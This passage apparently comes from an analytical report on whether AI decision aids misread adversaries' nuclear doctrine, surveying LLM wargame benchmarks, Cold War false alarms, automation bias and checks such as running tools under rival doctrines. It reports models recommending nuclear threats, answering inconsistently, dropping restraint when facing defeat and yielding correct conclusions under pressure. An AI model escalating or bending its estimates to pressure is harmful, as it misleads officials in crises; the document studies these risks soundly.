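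Mehmetcik measured how models expressed themselves, but their wording could still lead the other side to misread a government's intentions. Suppose A's foreign ministry uses a model to draft the same statement in two languages, and one version is a request and the other an ultimatum. B's software might interpret the ultimatum as a deliberate policy change, although nobody in A's government had decided on one.

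### Bias about countries and regions

A model may also give different countries different advice in the same situation. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and the company Scale AI have tested this twice, each time by changing the name of the country the model was advising.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2024 on 400 scenarios written by experts. The models tended to recommend more escalation when advising the United States and Britain than when advising China and Russia. When the only choice was whether to use force, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended force that often to China, Russia or India.

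*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern when it tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 were about escalation and the rest were about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Varying the countries and wording, and running each prompt five times, produced about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear weapons.

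The share of responses that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Averaged across the models, the share was 31 per cent when they advised North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States, the lowest of the nine nuclear-armed states.

The two benchmarks used different models and scenarios, and the later one measured nuclear options, so their results do not necessarily contradict each other. But together they make it hard to describe the bias as a general tendency to favour or restrain one side. Not every difference is an error, either. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so a model that recommends more nuclear threats to Pakistan may be reflecting its doctrine. The researchers had no expert answers to compare with the models'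 answers, and say their design cannot settle whether such differences are errors.

The researchers did find some signs that models use doctrine. In a smaller check, they allowed models to reject all the options and examined 136 responses by hand. A quarter of the responses advising China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. This shows that a model can recall a famous promise when advising China, but not how it would interpret a Chinese missile alert when advising the United States.

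The answers also varied between runs. The models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek gave the same answer all five times on 25 per cent of the prompts, while Gemini did so on 72 per cent. Gemini was also the most likely to recommend actual nuclear use, at 1.9 per cent, so a consistent model is not necessarily cautious. If two of B's analysts asked one model the same question and got different answers, they might look to A's behaviour for an explanation, even though the model alone had caused the difference.

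*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) varied the location of a crisis and kept everything else about it the same. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 played invented countries in 90 simulations set in the South China Sea, eastern Europe or the Middle East. The location had no significant effect on how often the models attacked civilian targets. The choice of model mattered more. Llama averaged 3.5 such attacks per simulation, while Gemini averaged 0.9.

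Location had some effect on attacks against sites with both civilian and military uses, such as ports and power stations. Gemini attacked these sites 1.8 times as often in the Middle East as in the South China Sea. This finding concerns the choice of targets rather than the reading of opponents, but it suggests that a place name can affect a model's assumptions even when the countries are imaginary.

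### What each test measured

| Study | What the researchers varied | What they measured | Evidence about reading an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Model | Actions | Indirect |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Model, format and players' backgrounds | Actions, compared with experts' | Indirect |
| Payne | Model and scenario | Forecasts, signals and actions | Forecasts of the rival's next move, with written reasons |
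| Touchent | Language and need to launch | One decision | None |
| Mehmetcik | Language | Tone of public statements | None |
| Jensen and colleagues (2025) | Country advised | Recommended actions | Indirect |
| Jensen and colleagues (2026) | Country advised and wording | Recommended actions and their consistency | A few references to the advised country's own doctrine |
| Drinkall | Model and region | Choice of targets | None |

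Newer models have since replaced the ones in these experiments, and it would be unsafe to assume that they behave the same way or have improved. In an earlier version of Mehmetcik's game, GPT-5.5 played the role that GPT-4o later took, and became much more coercive in Turkish. Mehmetcik attributes the difference between the two models to OpenAI's progress in training models to work in several languages, but GPT-4o is the older model. The comparison is also weak because the earlier version consisted of one long game in each language.

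### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests whether a model interprets the same signals differently when given different doctrines. Such an experiment would not be hard to build. Researchers could describe a crisis between two invented states, one of which disperses forty missile launchers, cancels leave and says nothing in public. Some runs would include a doctrine text explaining that the state disperses launchers as a warning. Others would include a text of the same length and tone explaining that it disperses them only before firing. A third group of runs would include no doctrine text.

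The model should estimate the likelihood ratio for the observed moves and list the other possible explanations, but it should not have to recommend a response. Specialists in military doctrine would read the same material and make their own estimates without seeing the model's.

The researchers would then need to score how much the model's estimates changed with the doctrine. Suppose the specialists give the ratios from the first example of A's launchers, 1.5 for the warning doctrine and 45 for the other, so that a 1 per cent chance of attack rises to about 1.5 or 31 per cent. A model that ignored the texts and used a ratio of 20 for both would estimate 17 per cent each time. That is close to the specialists' average of 16 per cent, so comparing only the averages would hide the model's large errors about both states.

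Adding real names would show whether a model relies on the text or on what it has already learned about a country. The researchers could attach the warning doctrine to "Russia" in some runs and to "France" in others. If the estimate changed a lot with the name and little with the text, better doctrinal documents would do little to correct it. The researchers could also run the test in the adversary's language and repeat each prompt many times, since both language and chance affect the answers. They could save much of the work by reusing Payne's published code for the nuclear game and the scenarios published by Jensen and colleagues. Some of those scenarios already include a second state whose name and doctrine researchers could change.

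The specialists are the weakest part of the design. The CIA's six analysts disagreed widely in 1969, so one expert's answer would be a poor standard. The researchers would need enough specialists to show where they agree, and should include people with firsthand knowledge of the doctrine, such as retired officers. A model that matched the specialists would still be wrong wherever they shared a mistake, as when most American analysts misjudged Soviet fear.

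Historical crises could provide a check on the specialists, because archives sometimes show what a move meant. But a model's training data probably covers the famous ones, so it might identify Able Archer from a few details and repeat what historians concluded. Obscure cases would be a fairer test, particularly ones from archives that opened after the model's training ended.

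## Whether people notice and overrule a machine's wrong reading

If a program misreads A's launchers, the person who receives the program's report is B's last protection. People in that position have stopped several false warnings of nuclear attack, and declassified American records describe some of these cases almost minute by minute.

### Missiles that existed only on a screen

Early on 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass Soviet raid with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion.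 NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live display. Hartinger (1980), the NORAD commander, reported after four months of work that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure.

The simulation was of a realistic all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, so the staff could not dismiss it as implausible and checked the sensors instead (Wright, 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*). The defence secretary, Harold Brown, reported to President Carter that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within a minute, because the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no missiles (report attached to a memo by Odom, 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). An emergency conference judged the warning false in under six minutes. Ten fighters took off, as did the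 president's airborne command post, without the president.

Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, told a more frightening story in his memoirs. An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to say that 250 missiles were coming, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and was a minute away from phoning Carter when the aide called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski and published it in 1996, so Brown's report, written within two weeks of the alarm, is better evidence for the timing. But Brown wanted to reassure Carter that the system had worked.

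The 1980 alarms were less realistic. On 3 June, SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200. A faulty 46-cent chip was randomly changing zeros to twos in messages that NORAD sent constantly to test its lines. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), SAC ordered bomber crews to start their engines in less than two minutes. NORAD's screens, which received their data by another route, showed nothing. The Pentagon's screens later showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed. SAC ended its alert after 33 minutes.

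Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated and found, in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), that every command post had recognised the error within minutes. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and they differed from post to post.

Recognising the error did not immediately stop the response. The duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior officers, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But under standing procedures, the conference also led Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for flight. The aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack.

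### Petrov's five missiles

Petrov had less information in September 1983. His satellite system reported one American launch and then four more, and ground radar could not check these reports until any missiles had travelled further. RFE/RL reports that his orders were to pass warnings to his superiors. He decided within minutes that this one was false, but in an account quoted in WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017), he was certain only 23 minutes later. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* reports that the radar showed nothing unusual.

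Petrov later said he judged the alarm false mainly because it showed only five missiles, and he had been trained to expect an all-out American attack. But the Pentagon had spent much of the previous decade developing smaller nuclear options. A colleague who had studied those options might have taken the alarm more seriously.

### Rockets that were really there

In mid-March 1980, Soviet forces fired submarine-launched missiles from the Kuril Islands area for training. American sensors detected them correctly. Odom (1980) reports in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the projected landing area for one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Duty officers called a conference and ended it five minutes later, once they had established that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. By then, crews had begun to move the president's airborne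 command post.

The Norwegian rocket incident of 25 January 1995 came closer to a misreading of doctrine. Norwegian and American scientists had launched the rocket to study the northern lights. *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (Russia Matters, 2020) collects Western and Russian accounts of what followed. Russian radar detected the rocket, and according to the former Russian diplomat Nikolai Sokov, computers classified it as a combat missile. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

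The rocket's path resembled that of an American Trident missile fired from a submarine. Russian officers had considered that the United States might open a war by exploding one such missile high above the ground to blind their radars. Petrov's reasoning would not have helped here, because such an attack would begin with a single missile.

Officers corrected the mistake within minutes, when they saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia, towards Spitsbergen. Accounts differ on how far up the alarm went. President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his "nuclear briefcase" for the first time, and some Western writers describe him as minutes from deciding whether to launch. In an interview with Russia Matters, Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the day after. He adds that the Russian system is not designed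 to respond to a single missile. His account is more convincing than the dramatic ones because he had spoken to people who knew how the system worked.

### The same checks applied to B

Most of these alarms were errors of detection, and even in the March 1980 and 1995 cases, officers could settle the matter by working out where a rocket was going. B's staff could apply the same checks to the report that A is preparing to attack:

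| Check | False alarms it helped to expose | What B's staff would find |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the attack with another kind of sensor | 1979, June 1980, 1983 | The launchers really have left their bases |
| Compare several command posts' screens | June 1980 | Every post has the same count |
| Ask whether a real attack would look like this | June 1980, 1983 | It would, if the staff share the software's assumption |
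| Work out where the missile will land | March 1980, 1995 | A has not fired a missile |

Three of these checks could make B's staff trust the software more, even though they would confirm only its count or what the staff already believed. The other check shows that no attack has started, but the software had not reported an attack. Perroots had the same problem during Able Archer, when he had accurate reports that Soviet readiness had risen but could not tell from them why.

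Adding people helps only if they think differently. Suppose each of ten officers has a 20 per cent chance of questioning the assumption about dispersal. If they reach their views independently, the chance that at least one questions it is 89 per cent. If all ten learned the assumption from the same manual and would question it only for the same reasons, the chance stays close to 20 per cent.

American warning staff also had a lot of practice. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine missile display conferences in the eighteen months to the end of June 1980, nearly seven a day. Staff held another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America, almost two a week. Officers learned from these conferences what a harmless signal looked like. B's staff would get far less practice at interpreting A's dispersals.

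Better detection would not prevent misinterpretation. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software under development for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. She also suggests that AI could identify faulty sensors. Suppose B has 100 false warnings, 90 from faulty detection and 10 from misinterpretation. If new software removes 80 of the detection errors, B is much better off, but 10 of its 20 remaining false warnings are misinterpretations.

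### What the successes leave untested

The alarms on record were ones people were right to dismiss, so they cannot show whether people would have recognised a real attack. Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead anyone to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers busy tracing stray data could have coped if a real attack had followed.

The alarms also came at fairly favourable moments. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his work, Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officials might have reacted more dangerously if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis. B's report, by contrast, arrives during a dispute over the strait, when its leaders already expect trouble.

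Sagan also criticises officials for blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape instead of their organisation, and he has a good case. Before the 1979 alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing and was turned down for lack of money. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, blames poor management and an attempt to adapt inadequate computers to the job.

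Precautions can alarm an adversary even when staff catch the error. SAC started its bombers' engines early because it could easily stop them again, and Hart and Goldwater thought this prudent. But a Soviet officer who learned that the engines were running might not have known that a faulty chip was the reason. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote privately to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980 journalists asked whether American precautions might set off Soviet warnings and start a chain reaction. An American defence official could only say that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

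### Deferring to a machine

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe a chain of human and machine failures. The Patriot's automated tracking failed, as did the equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly. The organisation's established practice of defaulting to automated settings made it easier for these errors to end in a shootdown.

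The Patriot crews had no time for a conference, because a crew that believes a missile is coming must fire quickly or risk being hit. It also cannot recall its own missile if it then discovers a mistake. In June 1980, SAC's first step was to start engines, so its staff had half an hour to resolve the confusion. B's bomber alert falls between these cases, because B can stand the crews down, but A's satellites will already have seen them.

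Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare air-defence incidents in the US Army and Navy in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. They warn that automation bias can erode people's ability to control a system. A government could therefore keep its promise of human control even if its operators rarely disagree with the machine.

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to test when people defer to advice. Participants had to identify aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI aid, and the researchers varied how competent the aid sounded. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to come closest to relying on it appropriately.

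The results fitted that pattern. Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little more knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. Task difficulty, participants' general trust in AI and how the aid's competence was described also affected the results.

The last of these matters for B, whose staff might trust the software's reading of A's launchers more after hearing that it had passed thousands of tests on rocket launches.

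Horowitz and Kahn chose members of the public partly because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and they saw no reason to expect such personnel to do this task differently from the public. That is reasonable for identifying aircraft, where the answer is either right or wrong, but less convincing for judging another government's motives, where a specialist may know much more than the public or may hold the same mistaken assumption the software relies on. The survey also could not reproduce the fear and exhaustion of a nuclear crisis.

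### RAND's wargame

Some machines may act before anyone can overrule them. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) is based partly on a wargame in which human players used AI and autonomous systems in a conventional conflict. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game.

Johnson cites this study's warning that machines are likely to misread attempts at de-escalation. RAND lists that warning among the implications for deterrence, separately from its observations of the game, so it is better to treat it as the researchers' expectation than as something the players saw happen. RAND calls the whole report exploratory, and one game cannot show how often machines would miss an offer to calm a crisis.

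The players also signalled resolve and commitment by changing how much autonomy their systems had, which gave the other side something new to misread. Suppose A lets its patrol boats operate without human approval to show B that it will not back down. B's software might count this as preparation for an attack, as it did with the launchers. B would have even less past behaviour to compare it with, since few such systems have been through a real crisis.

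In another article from 2020, Johnson argues that AI decision aids will be destabilising if they replace human critical thinking, empathy, creativity and intuition. The American false alarms offer little support for this, because officers identified them mainly by checking the sensors. Petrov's case supports it better, since he had to imagine how an American commander would start a war. But human intuition did not stop Soviet and American officials from misjudging each other's fears in 1983.

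### Human blind spots and accurate information

A program could also contribute to a disaster without making a mistake. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Slovic and Lin imagine a military exercise in which AI correctly detects missile launchers on the move, but a worried official misreads the movement. Unlike in B's case, the false inference is the official's rather than the software's, so correcting the software would not help.

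Slovic, an American psychologist, and Lin think AI can amplify weaknesses people already have. Reports and images may arrive faster than officials can take them in, and some will be false or lack context. People also tend to focus on one urgent goal, such as saving their own troops, and neglect consequences that are harder to picture. Slovic and Lin particularly emphasize psychic numbing, in which people's feelings don't keep pace with the number who suffer.

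They illustrate numbing with a survey of nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, but that a nuclear strike on a major city would end sooner and without further American troop deaths. Support for the strike was 31.6 per cent among those told it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and only 4 percentage points lower, at 27.6 per cent, in a separate group told it would kill 2 million.

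The researchers later showed participants both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 per cent. The comparison seems to have made killing 100,000 people look moderate. A decision aid that generates lists of options could likewise make a small nuclear attack more attractive by listing a larger one beside it, even if its casualty figures for every strike were accurate.

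The survey is good evidence that how accurate facts are presented can change people's choices. It is weaker evidence about AI, because participants were reacting to casualty figures and options, and the experiment did not test whether AI makes numbing worse. The participants were also members of the public considering an imaginary war, and they had already made one decision before they saw both options. An official with military advisers might respond differently, though a senior post does not obviously make it easier to imagine 2 million deaths.

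Slovic and Lin mainly propose that institutions restrain leaders, even when AI increases the pressure to act. B's rule against alerting bombers until a specialist has written down an innocent explanation would be one example. The rule would apply equally to the official who misread a correct report and the official who believed a false one.

### Training and familiarity

People can change how they respond to machines. After the alarm of 1979, NORAD did not launch fighters in June 1980. On 3 June, SAC's alert lasted 33 minutes and Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. When the same fault recurred on 6 June, NORAD immediately declared that it had no confidence in the displays. SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes, and there were no further alert actions.

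Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers and tankers at any sign of missile attack. After that, in most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. NORAD also added a display of the messages it was sending to other command posts, so its staff could now see false warnings in them.

This is evidence that experience can make people less likely to defer to a machine, although part of the improvement came from knowing about a particular fault. But if real missiles had appeared on SAC's screens on 6 June, officers who had just been through a false alarm might have taken longer to believe the warning.

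Horowitz and Kahn's survey also suggests that familiarity with AI matters, but they compared different people at one time and did not train anyone. Participants who knew a lot about AI may have differed in other ways, such as education or confidence. If the pattern does reflect learning, a short introductory course could do harm by moving officers from distrust to overconfidence. Kahn and colleagues also treat training as important, along with the design of the system and the habits of the organisation that uses it.

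Whether training helps an officer notice a wrong reading depends on what it covers. An officer who understands AI well may know that a language model can invent a source, or that a high percentage can rest on little data, and so be more likely to ask how the software reached a figure of 99 per cent. But if the software's explanation is that armies disperse launchers only before using them, the officer will accept it unless someone has taught them otherwise. The East German officers who stayed calm during Able Archer had read NATO's script, though they were not experts in computers.

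## Whether a wrong model of an adversary can be found in advance

Someone must notice the software's assumption about launchers before B can train its officers to question it. Better sensors will not reveal the assumption, but analysts, engineers and former officials have proposed other ways to look for it, and B could try most of them before a crisis begins.

### Running the tool under rival doctrines

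The most direct check is to run the software several times on the same observations, changing only the doctrine it assumes. B's engineers would enter the forty missing launchers once assuming that A disperses them almost only before firing, and again assuming that A also disperses them as a warning. In the original example, the estimates would be 31 per cent and about 1.5 per cent. B's leader would see both figures and know that the difference depends on why A disperses its launchers.

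This is easy if the software uses fixed weights, since an engineer can change one number and repeat the calculation. A language model is harder to test because its answer can change for reasons unrelated to doctrine, including chance. The models tested by Jensen and colleagues gave the same answer five times in a row on fewer than half of the escalation prompts, so B would have to run the model many times with each doctrine and compare the averages.

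Alarming language can also change a model's answer. Jensen and colleagues added two sentences to some scenarios, one stating that the state's survival was in danger and the other mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. With these additions, DeepSeek chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 8.3 percentage points more often, and GPT and GLM did so about 4 points more often. The other five models showed no significant change. A doctrine text that often refers to survival and nuclear strikes might have the same effect, regardless of what it said about launchers.

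*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested fourteen models and found that those most likely to reach correct conclusions under neutral conditions were often the most likely to change them when pressed towards a particular answer. If B's estimate falls from 31 to 1.5 per cent under the warning doctrine, the model may have interpreted the doctrine correctly, or it may just have followed the most recent text in its input.

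B could separate these explanations with two extra tests. In the first, B would tell the model that radar and satellites both show missiles in flight. A's doctrine on dispersal should then make almost no difference, so a model that still lowered its estimate would be too easily influenced. In the second, B would give the model the report of empty shelters along with a note from a senior official who is sure that A is bluffing but gives no reasons. The note should barely change the estimate.

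Even a well-run comparison exposes only the errors that differ from one doctrine to another. The software that counted A's single order three times would do so under both doctrines, reporting 9 per cent under the right one and 99 per cent under the wrong one. A reviewer might suppose that the correct figure lay between them, when it was 0.1 per cent.

Somebody must also think of the rival doctrines. Intelligence agencies have long used analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst lists several explanations and marks whether each piece of evidence fits each one. *Before the Action* (2026) tests how well language models generate hypotheses. It includes this method and the premortem, in which the analyst assumes that the leading explanation is wrong and works backwards to find the misread or missing evidence. *GroundWork* (2026) describes software that lets an analyst write two competing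 judgments and check both against a collection of documents. Its evaluation consisted of example uses and expert comments, which cannot show whether the software improves analysts' judgments.

The evidence from human analysts is discouraging. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) pointed out in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* that agencies recommended methods such as the analysis of competing hypotheses although nobody had rigorously tested them. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) then tested that method on fifty intelligence analysts in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*. The analysts trained in the method did not follow all of its steps. The study found mixed evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and some signs that it made judgments less consistent and less accurate.

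A program could follow every step, but it would still need an adversary model to determine whether a dispersal fits the explanation "A is about to attack" better than "A is giving a warning".

### Weighing the cost of a mistake

After studying the war scare of 1983, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board proposed that analysts describe each major interpretation in full, without having to settle on the right one. They would give each interpretation two weights: a rough probability, such as "two to one", and the risk to the country of wrongly rejecting it.

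The Board applied this to three readings of Soviet behaviour. Soviet leaders might have been talking up the danger of war to slow the American military build-up and divide the United States from its allies. They might have been exaggerating it because of a power struggle in the Kremlin and a poor economy. Or they might really have believed Washington was seeking superiority, possibly to strike first. The Board thought an analyst in 1984 could reasonably have considered propaganda or a power struggle the most likely explanation. But wrongly crediting Soviet leaders with fear would probably have done nothing to make war more likely, while wrongly dismissing a real fear might have led Washington to hold provocative exercises or move forces in ways that set off Soviet warnings.

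An invented case shows how the weights combine. B's analysts think there is a 75 per cent chance that A is bluffing and a 25 per cent chance that it is afraid. B will go ahead with planned manoeuvres near A's border if it treats A as bluffing and postpone them if it treats A as afraid. On its own scale, B rates the harm of wrongly dismissing A's fear at 100 and the harm of wrongly assuming it at 5.

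| What B does | Cost if A is bluffing (75%) | Cost if A is afraid (25%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats A as bluffing | 0 | 100 | 25 |
| Treats A as afraid | 5 | 0 | 3.75 |

B should postpone the manoeuvres even though it thinks A is probably bluffing. Given the harm each mistake would do, postponing is the better choice whenever the chance that A is afraid is above about 5 per cent. B's analysts could therefore overestimate that chance nearly fivefold and still give the right advice, and that margin is valuable when nobody can check their probabilities against experience.

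The estimates of harm are also guesses. Suppose a bluffing A would take the postponement as weakness and seize an island. If that raised the harm of wrongly assuming fear from 5 to 40, the expected harm of postponing would be 30, and B should go ahead. Postponing stops being the better choice once the harm of wrongly assuming fear exceeds a third of the harm of dismissing real fear. B's leaders would at least be arguing about consequences, which they may understand better than A's state of mind.

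The method helps much less when one of the readings is that A is about to attack. Suppose B must now decide whether to put its bombers on alert. An alert would do 100 units of harm if A is afraid. Leaving the bombers alone would do 5 units of harm if A is bluffing and 1,000 if A attacks. B still thinks bluffing is three times as likely as fear.

With the correct 1.5 per cent chance of attack, the expected loss is about 25 for an alert and 19 for leaving the bombers alone, so B should leave them. With the faulty software's 31 per cent, the expected loss is 17 for an alert and 313 for leaving them, so B should order the alert. The two weights can keep B from confusing fear with a bluff, but they cannot correct a bad estimate of the chance of attack.

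Listing alternatives is not enough either. Both of the 1984 estimates reportedly went to outside readers and included alternative scenarios, yet the analysts still defended one strong interpretation by explaining away the facts that did not fit. The Board thought analysts would change only if policymakers insisted. It based its argument on this one episode and did not test the method on others.

It also endorsed an idea from a December 1983 study of earlier intelligence failures, written by a panel that advised the CIA director: each estimate should list future developments that would change its conclusion. B's software could do this routinely. Beside its estimate for the forty launchers, it could show that the figure would rise sharply if warheads left their depots and fall if the launchers returned to base within a week. An officer who knew A well might then object that A's launchers always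 stay out for a month, which would reveal part of the model that the percentage alone did not show.

### Changing the instructions or the language

If a language model gives dangerous advice, its users can try changing its instructions. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, adapted the wargame that Rivera and colleagues had used to show models escalating. One small model, Mistral-7B, played all eight countries over 14 simulated days. Each action had a score from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation.

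Elbaum and Panter varied the instructions and the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. They ran ten simulations for each change:

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
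| Tell the model to plan for its goals while avoiding unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Tell the model to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Nuclear actions were already rare, at 0.08 per country in each simulation, and disappeared when the model had to consider de-escalation. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Tests of one model with a fixed list of 27 actions are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. They acknowledge both limits, and that they did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims.

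The smallest effect, 8 per cent, is the most interesting result for misread doctrine. It came from the research summary, which included warnings that adversaries might find offensive capabilities threatening and might misinterpret the model's actions. This is close to the information a designer would want B's software to use. Instructions to consider de-escalation worked far better, but a model can recommend calmer actions without representing the opponent more accurately. A lower temperature makes a model stick more closely to its most probable answer, which doesn't help if that answer comes from the wrong doctrine.

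A model's calmer behaviour may not last. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 showed restraint until it faced defeat by a deadline. Payne concludes that safety training seems to set thresholds for escalation rather than rule it out. An added instruction may be no more dependable than safety training.

Other researchers have tried to change the outlook reflected in a model's answers. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Michalak and colleagues, 2026) came mainly from Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The researchers asked five models ten questions from international surveys, on subjects such as happiness, trust in other people and national pride. They placed each model's answers on a two-dimensional map of cultural values and measured their distance from the average answers of people in each country.

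When the prompt named no country, all five models fell in a small, Western-leaning part of the map. Adding a line saying that the model was a citizen of a particular country reduced the average distance by between 29 and 56 per cent. The researchers then used software to search for a better instruction and tested the instructions it found on countries not used in the search. The best of these worked better than the simple line for four models, but Llama 3.3 did better with the simple line.

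One of OpenAI's downloadable models moved 4.29 units closer to Jordan's position on the map but only 0.14 units closer to the United States' position, where it had less room to improve. Some instructions improved the answers on average but made them worse for particular countries. All the tests were in English.

The starting position suggests that a model asked about a foreign government without further instructions may answer from a Western point of view. But Russian citizens' views on happiness don't explain Russian generals' decisions about missiles. The software could also search for better instructions only because the surveys had supplied the right answers, and B has no survey of A's general staff. If B's engineers used their own experts' opinion of A as the target, the search would find the instruction that best reproduced that opinion, including its mistakes.

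The effect of changing the language is even harder to predict. In Touchent's scenario where launching was the only way to win, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended a launch in 90 per cent of English runs and 43 per cent of Japanese ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate hardly changed. The arguments also varied with the language. When the country was already winning, Sonnet often cited the human cost in Japanese and disproportionate force in French. In Japanese, Gemini Pro 3.1 called the strike unnecessary.

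None of these models had learned anything new about the opponent, so asking in A's language is more useful for detecting an error than for correcting it. If B gets 5 per cent in one language and 30 per cent in the other from the same evidence, at least one answer is unreliable, but B cannot tell which.

### Asking the adversary

B could also try to learn from A what A's moves mean. Governments already have some ways to do this. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2015. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In 1988 they agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching long-range missiles from land or submarines, and in 1989 they also agreed to give notice of major exercises involving strategic bombers.

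A glossary is most useful for words such as *weishe* and *sderzhivanie*, whose usual English translations lose part of the meaning. An agreed entry noting that *weishe* can include forcing an opponent to act would give translators and designers a reason to allow for that meaning. But a glossary does not explain the purpose of a missile alert, and a government that wants rivals to be uncertain about its nuclear thresholds will not define them precisely there.

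Notification agreements cover the acts themselves, and can make an unannounced act stronger evidence of a coming attack. In the original example, A disperses its launchers in 60 per cent of crises in which it does not intend to attack. If A agrees to announce these dispersals and does so nine times out of ten, only 6 per cent of such crises will include an unannounced dispersal. Suppose A would still disperse without notice before 90 per cent of attacks. An unannounced dispersal then has a likelihood ratio of 15 and raises the estimated chance of attack from 1 to about 13 per cent. Without the agreement, a dispersal would raise it to only 1.5 per cent.

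If states A and B agree to notify each other of military movements, an honest notice from A reassures B, but a missing notice alarms B more than it would have without the agreement. In 1995 Norway announced a rocket launch, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. Notifications can make A and B safer only if each notice reaches the people and software that will interpret the movement.

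B can use a hotline to ask A about a missing notice. A's assurance that it means no harm is weak evidence by itself, but it is more credible if A adds something B can check, for example that its warheads are still in two named depots, which B may observe by satellite. A would have to reveal where its warheads are, which a frightened government may refuse to do.

Talks in quieter times could go further and cover why A disperses at all. The Board suggested a dialogue with the Soviet Union about the war scare, and wanted American officials to interview their Soviet and Eastern European counterparts while the political opening lasted. The BDM interviews with former Soviet officers later showed how much such conversations can reveal, but by then the Cold War was over, and B's designers need the answers while A still has reasons to conceal them.

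The Board also found gaps in what Americans knew about their own side. Many officials said they could not match secret American military activity with Soviet moves that might have been responses to it. The FBI noted that some American agencies had used double agents to pass on material about military plans that could be taken as evidence that the United States intended to strike first. A Soviet analyst who read that material correctly would have become more afraid.

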